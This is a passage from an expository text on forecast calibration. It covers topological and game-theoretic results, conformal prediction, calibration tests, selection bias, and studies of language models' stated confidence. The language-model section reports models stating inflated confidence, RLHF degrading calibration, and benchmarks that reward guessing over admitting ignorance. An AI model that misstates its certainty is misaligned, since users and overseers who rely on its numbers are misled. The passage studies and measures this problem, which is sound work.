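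Belot used a game to apply topology's own definitions of "rare" and "typical". Two players take turns extending a record of snowy and dry days, each adding as many days as they like. The first wants the forecaster to come out calibrated, and the second wants the opposite. On each turn, the second player follows the adversary's rule until the average discrepancy on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days reaches 25 points. If the record already holds 1,000 low-forecast days with no net error, another 1,000 such days are enough. The first player can bring the average back down, but the second raises it to 25 points again on every later turn, so it never settles at zero. Because the second player can always win, topologists classify the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated as rare and the others as typical.

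The probabilistic and topological senses of "rare" can disagree. With a fair coin, the probability that the share of heads never settles down is zero, yet such sequences are topologically typical. Topology therefore doesn't show how often a forecaster will fail in practice. Neither does Dawid's reply, because its probabilities come from the forecasters whose reliability is in question. Belot grants that a working statistician has little to worry about, because infinite sequences are remote from practice. He objects to the doctrine that rationality requires coherent probabilities updated on the evidence, because it would require people to be certain of success at a task where failure is topologically typical.

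### Calibration without knowledge

The adversary wins because he sees each forecast before he chooses the weather. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) shows that the forecaster wins if she can choose her forecast partly at random and he must choose the weather before the draw. Even if he knows her method and her whole record, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed rates on any sequence, without knowing how it is generated.

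A scheme with forecasts in steps of ten points shows how this can work. For each step, the forecaster keeps a running error: the number of snowy days that got this forecast, minus the number that the forecast implied. The error at 0% cannot be negative and the error at 100% cannot be positive, so either some step has an error of zero, and she uses that one, or the sign flips between two neighbours. Suppose the error is +6 at 40% and −3 at 50%. Snow tomorrow would worsen the first record or improve the second, depending on which forecast she gives, and a dry day would do the reverse. She picks 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Multiplying each running error by the change it would undergo, and averaging over her draw, gives

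$$\text{snow: } \tfrac13(6)(0.6)+\tfrac23(-3)(0.5)=0.2 \qquad \text{dry: } \tfrac13(6)(-0.4)+\tfrac23(-3)(-0.5)=0.2$$

This average determines how fast the squared errors grow, and it is the same small amount whichever weather the adversary chooses. Finer steps make it smaller.

*Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), sets out the general proof, which uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. If the adversary had to announce his probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them, rounded to the nearest step, and would be calibrated up to the rounding. By the minimax theorem, a player in a finite game between two opponents who may both randomise can guarantee the same average result whether or not the opponent announces his strategy first. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does equally well without the announcement.

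A good calibration score therefore does not prove that a forecaster knows anything. Foster and Vohra's survey illustrates this with weather that alternates between dry (0) and wet (1). In the table below, calibration error is the reliability term of the Brier score, and refinement is the rest of the score, uncertainty minus resolution. Lower is better in every column.

| Forecasts for 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
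|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% and 100% in turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% in turn | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Only the third forecaster fails the calibration test, although she has spotted the pattern and the first has not. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that the Brier score reflects expertise and that nobody should test experts by calibration alone. On their account, expertise is the ability to group similar days together, which randomising forecasts cannot produce.

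An examiner could also add selection rules, which pick the days to check. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain, a constant 50% forecast of rain passes on all days, on odd days and on even days, but fails on days that follow two dry ones. In *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003) showed that a forecaster can satisfy any countable list of such rules on every sequence, and the list can include every rule that a computer could apply. To satisfy the rule about two dry days, she must eventually forecast rain after them, so a rich list makes her learn the pattern. As Foster and Vohra explain, the guarantee is that her past forecasts will match past frequencies at some distant date, not that her forecasts from then on will be right.

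Even when a forecaster is calibrated without knowing the pattern behind the events, its forecasts are the best guide for a user who knows nothing else. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves this for arbitrary sequences and any bounded stakes. If it rains every other day and the forecast is always 50%, a user who knows only the forecast may do best to carry an umbrella every day, while someone who knew the pattern would carry it half as often.

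A program can also calibrate an expert's forecasts. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the share of rainy days so far among the days that got the same forecast. The third forecaster's 10% and 90% then become 0% and 100% once each has been used. On any sequence, this lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the forecaster's calibration error. Marx and colleagues built algorithms that do something similar for many kinds of forecast, including ranges for quantities such as energy demand, while nearly matching the score of the best available expert. These algorithms need no randomness because they count forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% partly in the same group, which removes the sharp boundary at 50% that the adversary exploits. The bound on their calibration error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many forecasts.

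### A guarantee bought with an assumption

These results make no assumption about the world, but their guarantees need many cases. Conformal prediction can give a guarantee from a small number of cases because it makes one assumption. It produces a range or set of answers instead of a probability, and guarantees how often the true answer will fall inside.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. In split conformal prediction, the common version of conformal prediction, she fits any model to some of her past patients and sets aside others, say 99, for calibration. For each of the 99, she records the absolute difference between the predicted and actual fall, then takes the 90th smallest of these errors. If that is 6 mmHg and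 the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for a new patient, she states a range of 6 to 18 mmHg.

The new patient's miss, which is still unknown, brings the total to 100. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, the new miss is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the stated range contains the true answer. Ties can only raise this chance. For coverage of 1 − α with n calibration cases, the rule uses the miss with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With a target of 90% and fewer than nine calibration cases, that rank exceeds n, so the range is infinitely wide.

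The argument holds whether the model is good or poor. A poor model makes large errors, so its ranges are wide, but they contain the true value as often as a good model's do.

The calibration guarantee depends on the cases being exchangeable. This means that every ordering of them is equally probable, so a case's position gives no information about it. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack, even though each card affects what can come next. Patients are not exchangeable if the hospital changes its treatment between the 99th and the 100th, and the forecaster's errors on the first 99 contain no sign of the change.

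Even with exchangeable patients, the 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the doctor might have drawn. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that coverage varies somewhat from one set to another. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives a formula for the distribution of coverage. With 99 cases, it is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. About 6% of doctors who followed the recipe would get ranges that contain the truth less than 85% of the time. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

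The 90% is also an average over patients. If the ranges contain the truth for 95% of four fifths of the patients and for 70% of the rest, the overall coverage is

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 76\% + 14\% = 90\%$$

The guarantee holds even though the range fails three times as often as promised for a group that includes one patient in five. Barber and colleagues remark that coverage for patients under 25 could even be zero, if higher coverage among older patients made up for it.

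A patient would like 90% coverage for people exactly like her. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showing that if patients' measurements vary continuously, a method that guarantees such coverage for every possible distribution must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient. Nobody in the data matches her exactly, and without further assumptions, people with precisely her values could react quite differently from those in the data.

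The next best guarantee would be 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. The doctor can achieve this by using ranges with 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fall on one tenth of the patients, that group's error rate is 0.5%/0.1 = 5%. But these ranges are usually much wider, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control (2025)* still treats these limits as fundamental and surveys methods that offer weaker guarantees or make stronger assumptions.

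The doctor can make a promise to groups that she has listed in advance. If the groups don't overlap, she can apply the ranking rule separately to men under 25, men from 25 to 35 and so on, as long as each group has enough calibration cases. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest range required for any group the patient belongs to. Somebody still has to choose the groups, as with multicalibration.

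### What an outside check adds

An outside examiner can at least consider that a forecaster may be miscalibrated, a possibility to which a coherent forecaster gives probability zero. But an examiner who assumes nothing about the world may be unable to tell an informed forecaster from an ignorant one. Foster and Vohra's survey reports a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that return a verdict after a finite number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes such a test with, say, 95% probability, then a forecaster who knows only the test can pass it with the same probability by randomising her forecasts, whatever the weather does. Keeping the test secret does not help, because she can prepare for a random mixture of tests.

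The builders of most learned models are not trying to trick a test, and passing one without knowing anything about the outcomes may take more computation than anyone has. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a problem with no known fast solution. The theorem still matters to a hospital that buys a model, because the vendor may have added a layer that continually corrects the probabilities. In that case, a good calibration score is evidence about the layer, and the hospital has to check the Brier score to learn anything about the model underneath.

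A Brier score needs something to compare it with. A score of 0.25 is poor if rainy and dry days alternate, but it is the best possible if each day is an independent coin toss, and the examiner often doesn't know which is true. Foster and Vohra say such scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate one against an unknown source. Which forecaster does better can also depend on the score used. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another proper score.

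A second forecaster makes a sharper test possible. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that two forecasters who are both calibrated on every computable selection of days must agree in the long run. If one kept giving forecasts ten percentage points higher than the other's, an examiner could select those days, and the observed rate could match at most one of them. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart turned this idea into a test that checks each forecaster's calibration given what the others forecast, and Foster and Vohra report that ignorance is not enough to pass it. The test helps only if at least one forecaster is informed. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that forecasters can pass a comparative test with false forecasts when none of them knows the truth.

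The alternative is to restrict which processes could have generated the data, for example by assuming exchangeability. Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues proposed a weaker assumption, that the data come from a process a forecaster can eventually finish learning. In their test, the forecaster must name the date by which she will have learned enough, and an uninformed forecaster cannot reliably pass.

The examiner in all of these checks can be a program, which can rank misses, compare two forecasters and, as in the snow game, predict perfectly where another program fails. Verifying the assumption behind the check is harder to automate, because the forecaster's record cannot establish it. Whether next month's patients are exchangeable with last month's depends on facts such as a new admission policy, which may be missing from both the model's inputs and the examiner's data.

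## What a language model's stated confidence is worth

The pneumonia network could output only a number between 0 and 1, whereas a language model outputs text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, which it computes from the text so far. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and a confidence level, the reply may be "Canberra, 95%". The model generates the "95%" by the same process as "Canberra", and the figure will match the observed frequency of correct answers only if something in the training made it do so.

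### Ways to get a number

Some language models let the user read the token probabilities directly. For a question x and an answer y made up of T tokens, their product is the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model will write exactly those words, which isn't the probability that they are true. The product also falls as answers get longer. For example, twenty tokens at 95% each come to 36%. Testers therefore often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 95% here, or ask a multiple-choice question and read only the probability of the chosen letter.

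Measuring agreement requires no access to the model's internals. The user asks the same question ten times and counts how many answers have the same meaning. Seven matching answers give a confidence of 70%, but this takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer. If the model has learned a common misconception, all ten answers may repeat it.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while producing its answer. Researchers train it on questions with known answers to predict whether the model will be right. The remaining method is to ask the model to state its confidence, which works with any model and takes almost no extra computation.

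These methods measure different things, so they can disagree. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence and found one reason. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, however bad the reasoning was. In the three models that allowed the comparison, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were usually slightly worse calibrated.

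Different methods of measuring a model's confidence can give different results for the same reasoning. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of individual reasoning steps in three ways. For the model QwQ-32B on very hard expert questions, average confidence was 82% when measured from hidden states, 61% from token probabilities and 70% from agreement between resampled steps. Some of this spread comes from scaling, because the token-based method divides its raw score by eight and caps it at 1 so that it resembles a probability.

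A model's tone is also a poor guide to its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained further on long worked solutions. The retrained versions hesitated and corrected themselves much more in their writing, but their internal confidence stayed high. On graduate-level science questions, one model's score for how decisive its language sounded fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after retraining, while its internal confidence, measured from its hidden states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89.

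A confidence method can also score well while ignoring the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a forecaster that was given the difficulty of each question but not the answer. Its ECE was 0.01, and its AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, was 0.83. Real methods come close to this. In several answers to the same question sampled from 11 models, a difference in meaning changed the stated confidence by only about 3 percentage points beyond its ordinary variation on one set of questions and 7 on another. If a model states 90% confidence in each of two incompatible answers, at least one of the figures is badly wrong.

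### Before and after preference training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. This training minimises log loss, a proper score like the Brier score, so it rewards next-token probabilities that match the actual frequencies in the text. Early large base models were often fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

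Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. These comparisons don't reward a match between probabilities and frequencies, and people may well prefer a confident reply. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented worse calibration at this stage. It also notes, following others, that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which gives developers who want a high score an incentive to train the model to guess.

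Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, repeated the GPT-4 test on open models from five developers and found the same damage in most families, with Mistral's models as an exception. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question. On an easy test, such a model can have an ECE close to zero, like the constant forecaster described earlier, even though its probabilities are useless for finding its errors.

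Results differed among models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, the probabilities collapsed onto one option in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their written reasoning, and their token probabilities stayed spread out and fairly well calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect the developers' training methods caused the difference, but they had no access to the details and call this a hypothesis.

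They also collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions and tested four ways of assigning a confidence to each. Only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and, in instruction-tuned models, did not correlate with accuracy. The models were small by current standards, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Every question had a checkable final answer, and agreement is much harder to define for an essay or a treatment plan.

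### Eleven models and a life table

Stated confidence did better in the study by Michael and colleagues, who tested 11 models, including large commercial ones. They preregistered the study, filing their plan before collecting the data. On average across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Answers with higher stated confidence were also more often correct.

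The nine-point gap depends heavily on the choice of questions. On reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a college admission test, OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. On logic puzzles from the law-school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have known since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A test with more easy questions would have made the same 11 models look less overconfident, or even underconfident.

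The way a question is asked also affects a model's stated confidence. Michael and colleagues showed models a set of ready-made answers, 52% of them true, and told the models the answers were their own. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 96%, and o3's was 54%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite separate evidence that instruction-tuned models state more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

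Ordinary question sets have another drawback: nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a model. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which the difficulty comes from official American life tables. The model learns a person's sex and the age they have reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The tester can calculate the true probability. If the person has reached age a, the guess is k and the allowed error is r years, it is

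$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a)\, q_i$$

where S<sub>i</sub>(a) is the chance that someone who has reached age a lives to age i, and q<sub>i</sub> is the chance of dying at age i for those who get there. An 80-year-old's age at death is easy to guess to within 20 years. A newborn's is nearly impossible to guess to within one.

The models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% on the one-year questions, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% on the 20-year questions, where it was 92.0%. Ten of the 11 models were nearly as accurate as possible. Their guesses were right between 53.0% and 54.5% of the time on average, and the best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time. Yet the ECE of those ten ranged from 0.025 to 0.267, so models with almost equal accuracy differed widely in how well their stated confidence matched it.

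Michael and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The worst-calibrated model, Claude Haiku 3, stated about 80% confidence on average and barely lowered it as the questions got harder.

Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables, which are public. A language model that Michael and colleagues used as a judge found clear signs of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. That leaves few untainted answers from these three. The two Claude reasoning models give a fairer comparison because their answers showed almost no clear signs of table values. On the answers without any sign of the tables, their ECEs were 0.037 and 0.071, while the best chat model with a large number of such answers, GPT-4o, had 0.084. Reasoning models are probably still better calibrated,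 but the evidence comes from one developer's models and is less dramatic than the averages suggest.

Asking a model about future events would ensure that it can't have memorized the answers. The tester would then have to wait for the outcomes, and would see only whether each event happened, not how probable it was. Forecasting tournaments work this way, but they rank entrants against each other by score. An AI system could therefore win one even if the events it gave a 30% chance didn't happen about 30% of the time.

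### Two hundred private questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps its questions private to guard against remembered answers. It has 50 four-option questions in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, looking up a particular word in a well-known text, and questions that its makers call unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated a probability each time.

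Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, 0.103 each. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% can expect

$$0.25 \times (0.25-1)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.25-0)^2 = 0.1875$$

Five of the 15 models did worse than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues present the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on how predictable the outcomes are, as the earlier decomposition showed. Here the outcome is whether the forecaster's own answer is right. A forecaster who is right with frequency a, and states a every time, scores a(1 − a). This is a useful baseline because anyone who knows a model's accuracy can achieve it without using the model's stated probabilities. The third column of numbers below gives this baseline for each forecaster, and the last column shows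 how much the stated probabilities improved on it.

| Forecaster | Correct answers | Brier score | Always stating own accuracy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
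| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |
| Random guesser stating 25% | 25% | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0 |

The three leaders have nearly equal Brier scores, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview owes its score largely to getting more answers right, whereas the volunteer gained the most from stated probabilities. The volunteer also had the lowest ECE of anyone, 0.053. "Worse than guessing" is a harsh description of some of the five. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the random guesser, but its stated probabilities carried information about which answers were right. A user would have done much better to ignore Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated probabilities and assume 55% for every answer.

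One volunteer is a weak baseline for "human" performance, and the volunteer's four category scores (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, not the reported 70.5%. The design also makes confidence easier to judge than in ordinary use. Simply stating the volunteer's average for each category would improve the Brier score by about 0.068, and this takes little self-knowledge because the categories, such as sums and questions about a kiosk, are easy to tell apart.

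On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25%, the figure for a pure guess, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the models were right far more often than that. The researchers call this underconfidence and consider it the safer kind of error. The result also suggests that the questions are not quite unknowable. Perhaps kiosks in Madrid tend to be a certain colour, or the wrong options are easy to spot. Outsiders cannot look for such clues because the questions are private. There are also only 50 questions, so chance alone would often move a guesser's success rate by six points in either direction.

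More reasoning seemed to help up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Newer models were not reliably better, since Flash-Lite, the worst of the 15, was among the most recent Google models tested.

### Training a model to state better numbers

If developers can train a model towards answers that people like, they can also train it towards honest probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a program samples answers from the model, gives each a reward, and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examine several rewards that depend on stated confidence. The simplest, known as RLCR, is

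$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The subtracted part is the Brier score for a single answer, so honest probabilities again do best. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the best attainable expected reward is p², so the model can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0%.

The reward works less well in practice because training can only reward confidence levels that the model states. Wang and colleagues found that three untrained models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong, so training could rarely reward low confidence. After RLCR, the average confidence came closer to the average accuracy, but the model still used only a few values. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, while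 its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 60%, so right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. CalibSFT then selects training examples so that every target value appears equally often, and the model learns low confidence from the wrong answers without learning to copy their faulty reasoning.

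All the training used mathematics problems. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly trivia and reading comprehension.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other questions | Accuracy, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 45.4% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.315 | 0.515 | 43.9% |
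| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 44.0% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 45.7% |

Calibration training transferred only partly to new kinds of question. In both versions, the error on unfamiliar questions was more than double the error on mathematics, and an average gap of 18 points is still too large for most decisions. The preparatory round on its own nearly halved the ECE on unfamiliar questions, from 0.469 to 0.255, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The stated confidences therefore became more accurate on average but slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

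The evidence that calibration carries over to new wordings is weaker. Wang and colleagues improved calibration with percentages, with scores from 0 to 9 and with the words "low", "medium" and "high", but they trained a separate model for each format, so their results don't show whether a model trained to state percentages would stay calibrated when a user asks for a word. Xia and colleagues reworded the instructions in ten ways for models without such training, and stated confidence barely changed. This stability isn't evidence of calibration, because a model that gave 95% for every answer would be just as stable. On obscure trivia, the stable confidence scores had an ECE of 0.61.

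### Checking the number before using it

The documentation for a new model seldom includes calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the release reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Results for older models are a poor substitute, because calibration varied a lot even among models from the same developer.

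A local check takes some work but no special skill. Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a language model to answer questions about drug interactions, with a pharmacist reviewing only the answers whose stated confidence is below 90%. The pharmacy collects 400 past questions with known answers and puts them to the model with the exact prompt it will use in service. If 200 of the answers have a stated confidence of 90% or more, averaging 95%, and 170 of those (85%) are right, the model is overconfident, because with 200 answers chance would typically shift the result by only one or two points from 95%. Of the answers that skip review, 15% will be wrong instead of the expected 5%.

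The pharmacy could correct the figure with one of the recalibration methods described earlier, but the hard-easy effect makes a single correction risky. Suppose that half of the 200 questions concerned common drugs, with 97 right, and half concerned rare ones, with 73 right. The corrected figure of 85% is too low for common drugs and too high for rare ones. If rare drugs later make up 80% of the questions, the success rate falls to 0.2 × 97% + 0.8 × 73% = 77.8%, and the stated confidence would not reveal the change. The pharmacy should therefore check the groups separately and send every question about rare drugs to the pharmacist. It could also ask each of the 400 questions ten times, to see whether agreement among the answers separates right from wrong better than the stated confidence does. Given the results on long answers, the extra queries may well be worthwhile.

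The check is no longer valid once the developer updates the model. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) studied successive snapshots of open models during their initial training, focusing on questions that one snapshot answered correctly and another did not. For one model on quiz questions, a measure based on agreement had an AUROC of 0.886 over all questions, almost as good as the 0.890 of a method trained on the later snapshots themselves. On the questions where the model's knowledge had changed, the agreement measure scored 0.760 and the trained method 0.825. Much of a model's apparent knowledge of its own limits may be a sense of which questions are generally hard, and that goes out of date as the model learns.

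If the stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, the pharmacy can use it as a probability for that kind of question, with that prompt and that version of the model. If the numbers are off but higher ones still go with more correct answers, the pharmacy can use them to choose which answers the pharmacist reads first. A program can run the comparison and repeat it after every update, but somebody who knows pharmacology has to supply or approve the 400 correct answers. Open-ended requests, such as a summary of a patient's history, often have no agreed standard for a correct answer. Without one, a confidence of 90% on the summary is untested, and the pharmacy should not use it to decide whether anyone reads the summary.

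## Skewed samples: how selection makes and hides patterns

The way the pharmacy collects questions and answers to check its language model can change the result. Suppose the pharmacists log every wrong answer the model gives in use, but only one in five right answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the log contains those 50 wrong answers and 190 of the 950 right ones. The error rate in the log is 50/240, or 21%, while the true rate is 5%.

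Selection is any process that makes some cases more likely than others to enter the data. Statisticians represent it with an indicator S, which is 1 for a case in the data and 0 for a case outside it. The user of a model wants P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the findings, among all the cases the model will meet. An algorithm sees only cases with S = 1, so it estimates P(Y | X, S = 1) instead. Bayes' rule connects the two, most simply in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

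$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,S=1)}{P(Y=0\mid x,S=1)}=\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}\times\frac{P(S=1\mid x,Y=1)}{P(S=1\mid x,Y=0)}$$

The last fraction, the selection ratio, compares how often positive and negative cases with the same findings enter the data. In the pharmacy's log, where a wrong answer counts as positive, the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, which turns true odds of 1 to 19 into 5 to 19.

### Selection on inputs

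If entry depends only on the findings, the selection ratio is 1, and the data give the right probability for every kind of case they contain. Only the mix of cases is wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a shift in which P(X) differs between the training data and the target population but P(Y | X) does not. One example in the survey is an image classifier that is trained on photographs and then has to label paintings. The images differ, but a picture of a chair should still be labelled "chair".

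A model that gave the exact P(Y | X) for every case would stay calibrated under covariate shift. Real models are coarser, and their calibration can depend on the mix of cases. In the earlier example, a model gave 600 patients a 20% risk of death when half had a true risk of 10% and the other half 30%. Suppose the halves differ in a recorded finding that the model ignores, and another hospital sees five patients of the riskier type for every one of the safer type. The death rate among patients given a 20% risk there is then (10% + 5 × 30%)/6, or 26.7%, although the risk for each type is unchanged.

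The standard correction is importance reweighting, which weights each training case by its frequency in the target population divided by its frequency in the data. Here the safer patients make up 1/6 of the target population but half of the data, so each gets a weight of 1/3, while each riskier patient gets 5/3. The 30 deaths among the safer patients then count as 10 and the 90 among the riskier ones as 150, which gives a death rate of 160/600, or 26.7%. Reweighting also adds noise, because the result now depends heavily on half of the patients. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 600 weighted records are about as informative as 415 unweighted ones.

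Computing the weights requires knowing how common each kind of patient is at the second hospital, and the first hospital's records don't contain that. Weights also can't replace patients who are missing altogether, so if nobody in the data is over 90, the model has to extrapolate to patients that old. If entry into the data depended on something unrecorded that also affects the outcome, the selection ratio is not 1, and weighting by the recorded findings leaves some of the error.

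### Selection on outcomes

Developers often select training cases by outcome deliberately. Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A random sample would contain too few ill people to learn from, so a developer trains a model on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who don't. In this training data, 40 of the ill people and 10 of the healthy ones have the same findings as a particular patient, so the model correctly gives a probability of 80% for the training data. But a population of 100,000 contains 1,000 ill people and 99,000 healthy ones. At the same rates, 40 ill people and 990 healthy ones have these findings, so the patient's probability of disease is 40/1,030, or 3.9%.

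Anyone who knows the two base rates can make this correction without retraining the model:

$$\text{corrected odds}=\text{model's odds}\times\frac{\text{true base odds}}{\text{training base odds}}=4\times\frac{1/99}{1/1}=\frac{4}{99}$$

The same correction works for label shift, in which the share of positives changes between training and use but the typical findings of positives and of negatives do not. It subtracts 4.6 from every patient's log-odds score, so the AUROC stays the same. The uncorrected model would even show perfect calibration in a held-out test on the balanced data.

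Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, point out that this kind of selection leaves odds ratios unchanged, even though the probabilities are wrong. If a symptom triples the odds of disease in the balanced sample, it also triples them in the population. Medical researchers rely on this in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't.

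The true base rate must come from outside the sample. With a base rate of 10% instead of 1%, the same 80% would become 31%. The ill people in the sample must also be typical of ill people in general. If the developer recruited them at a specialist clinic, where the disease is usually advanced, their findings will be more pronounced than those of new patients, and changing the base rate will not correct for this difference.

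Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) warn in their editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that the share of positive results that are correct can drop sharply where a disease is rare. They recommend calibration as a more robust and transportable property, but this overstates how well calibration transfers. The model in the example is perfectly calibrated on its balanced sample, yet its prediction of 80% is about 20 times too high in the population.

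### Selection on a common effect

Selection can also create a pattern that doesn't exist in the whole population. Suppose diseases A and B each affect 10% of people, independently, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. Of 10,000 people, 100 have both diseases, 900 have only A, 900 have only B and 8,100 have neither.

| Group | People | With disease A | Share with A |
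|---|---|---|---|
| Population, with B | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Population, without B | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |
| Inpatients, with B | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Inpatients, without B | 900 | 900 | 100% |

A model trained on inpatients would learn that B protects against A. The rule would be right for every held-out inpatient, because anyone in this hospital without B must be there for A. If the model were applied to the whole population, it would predict A with certainty for 9,000 people without B, and 8,100 of them would be healthy.

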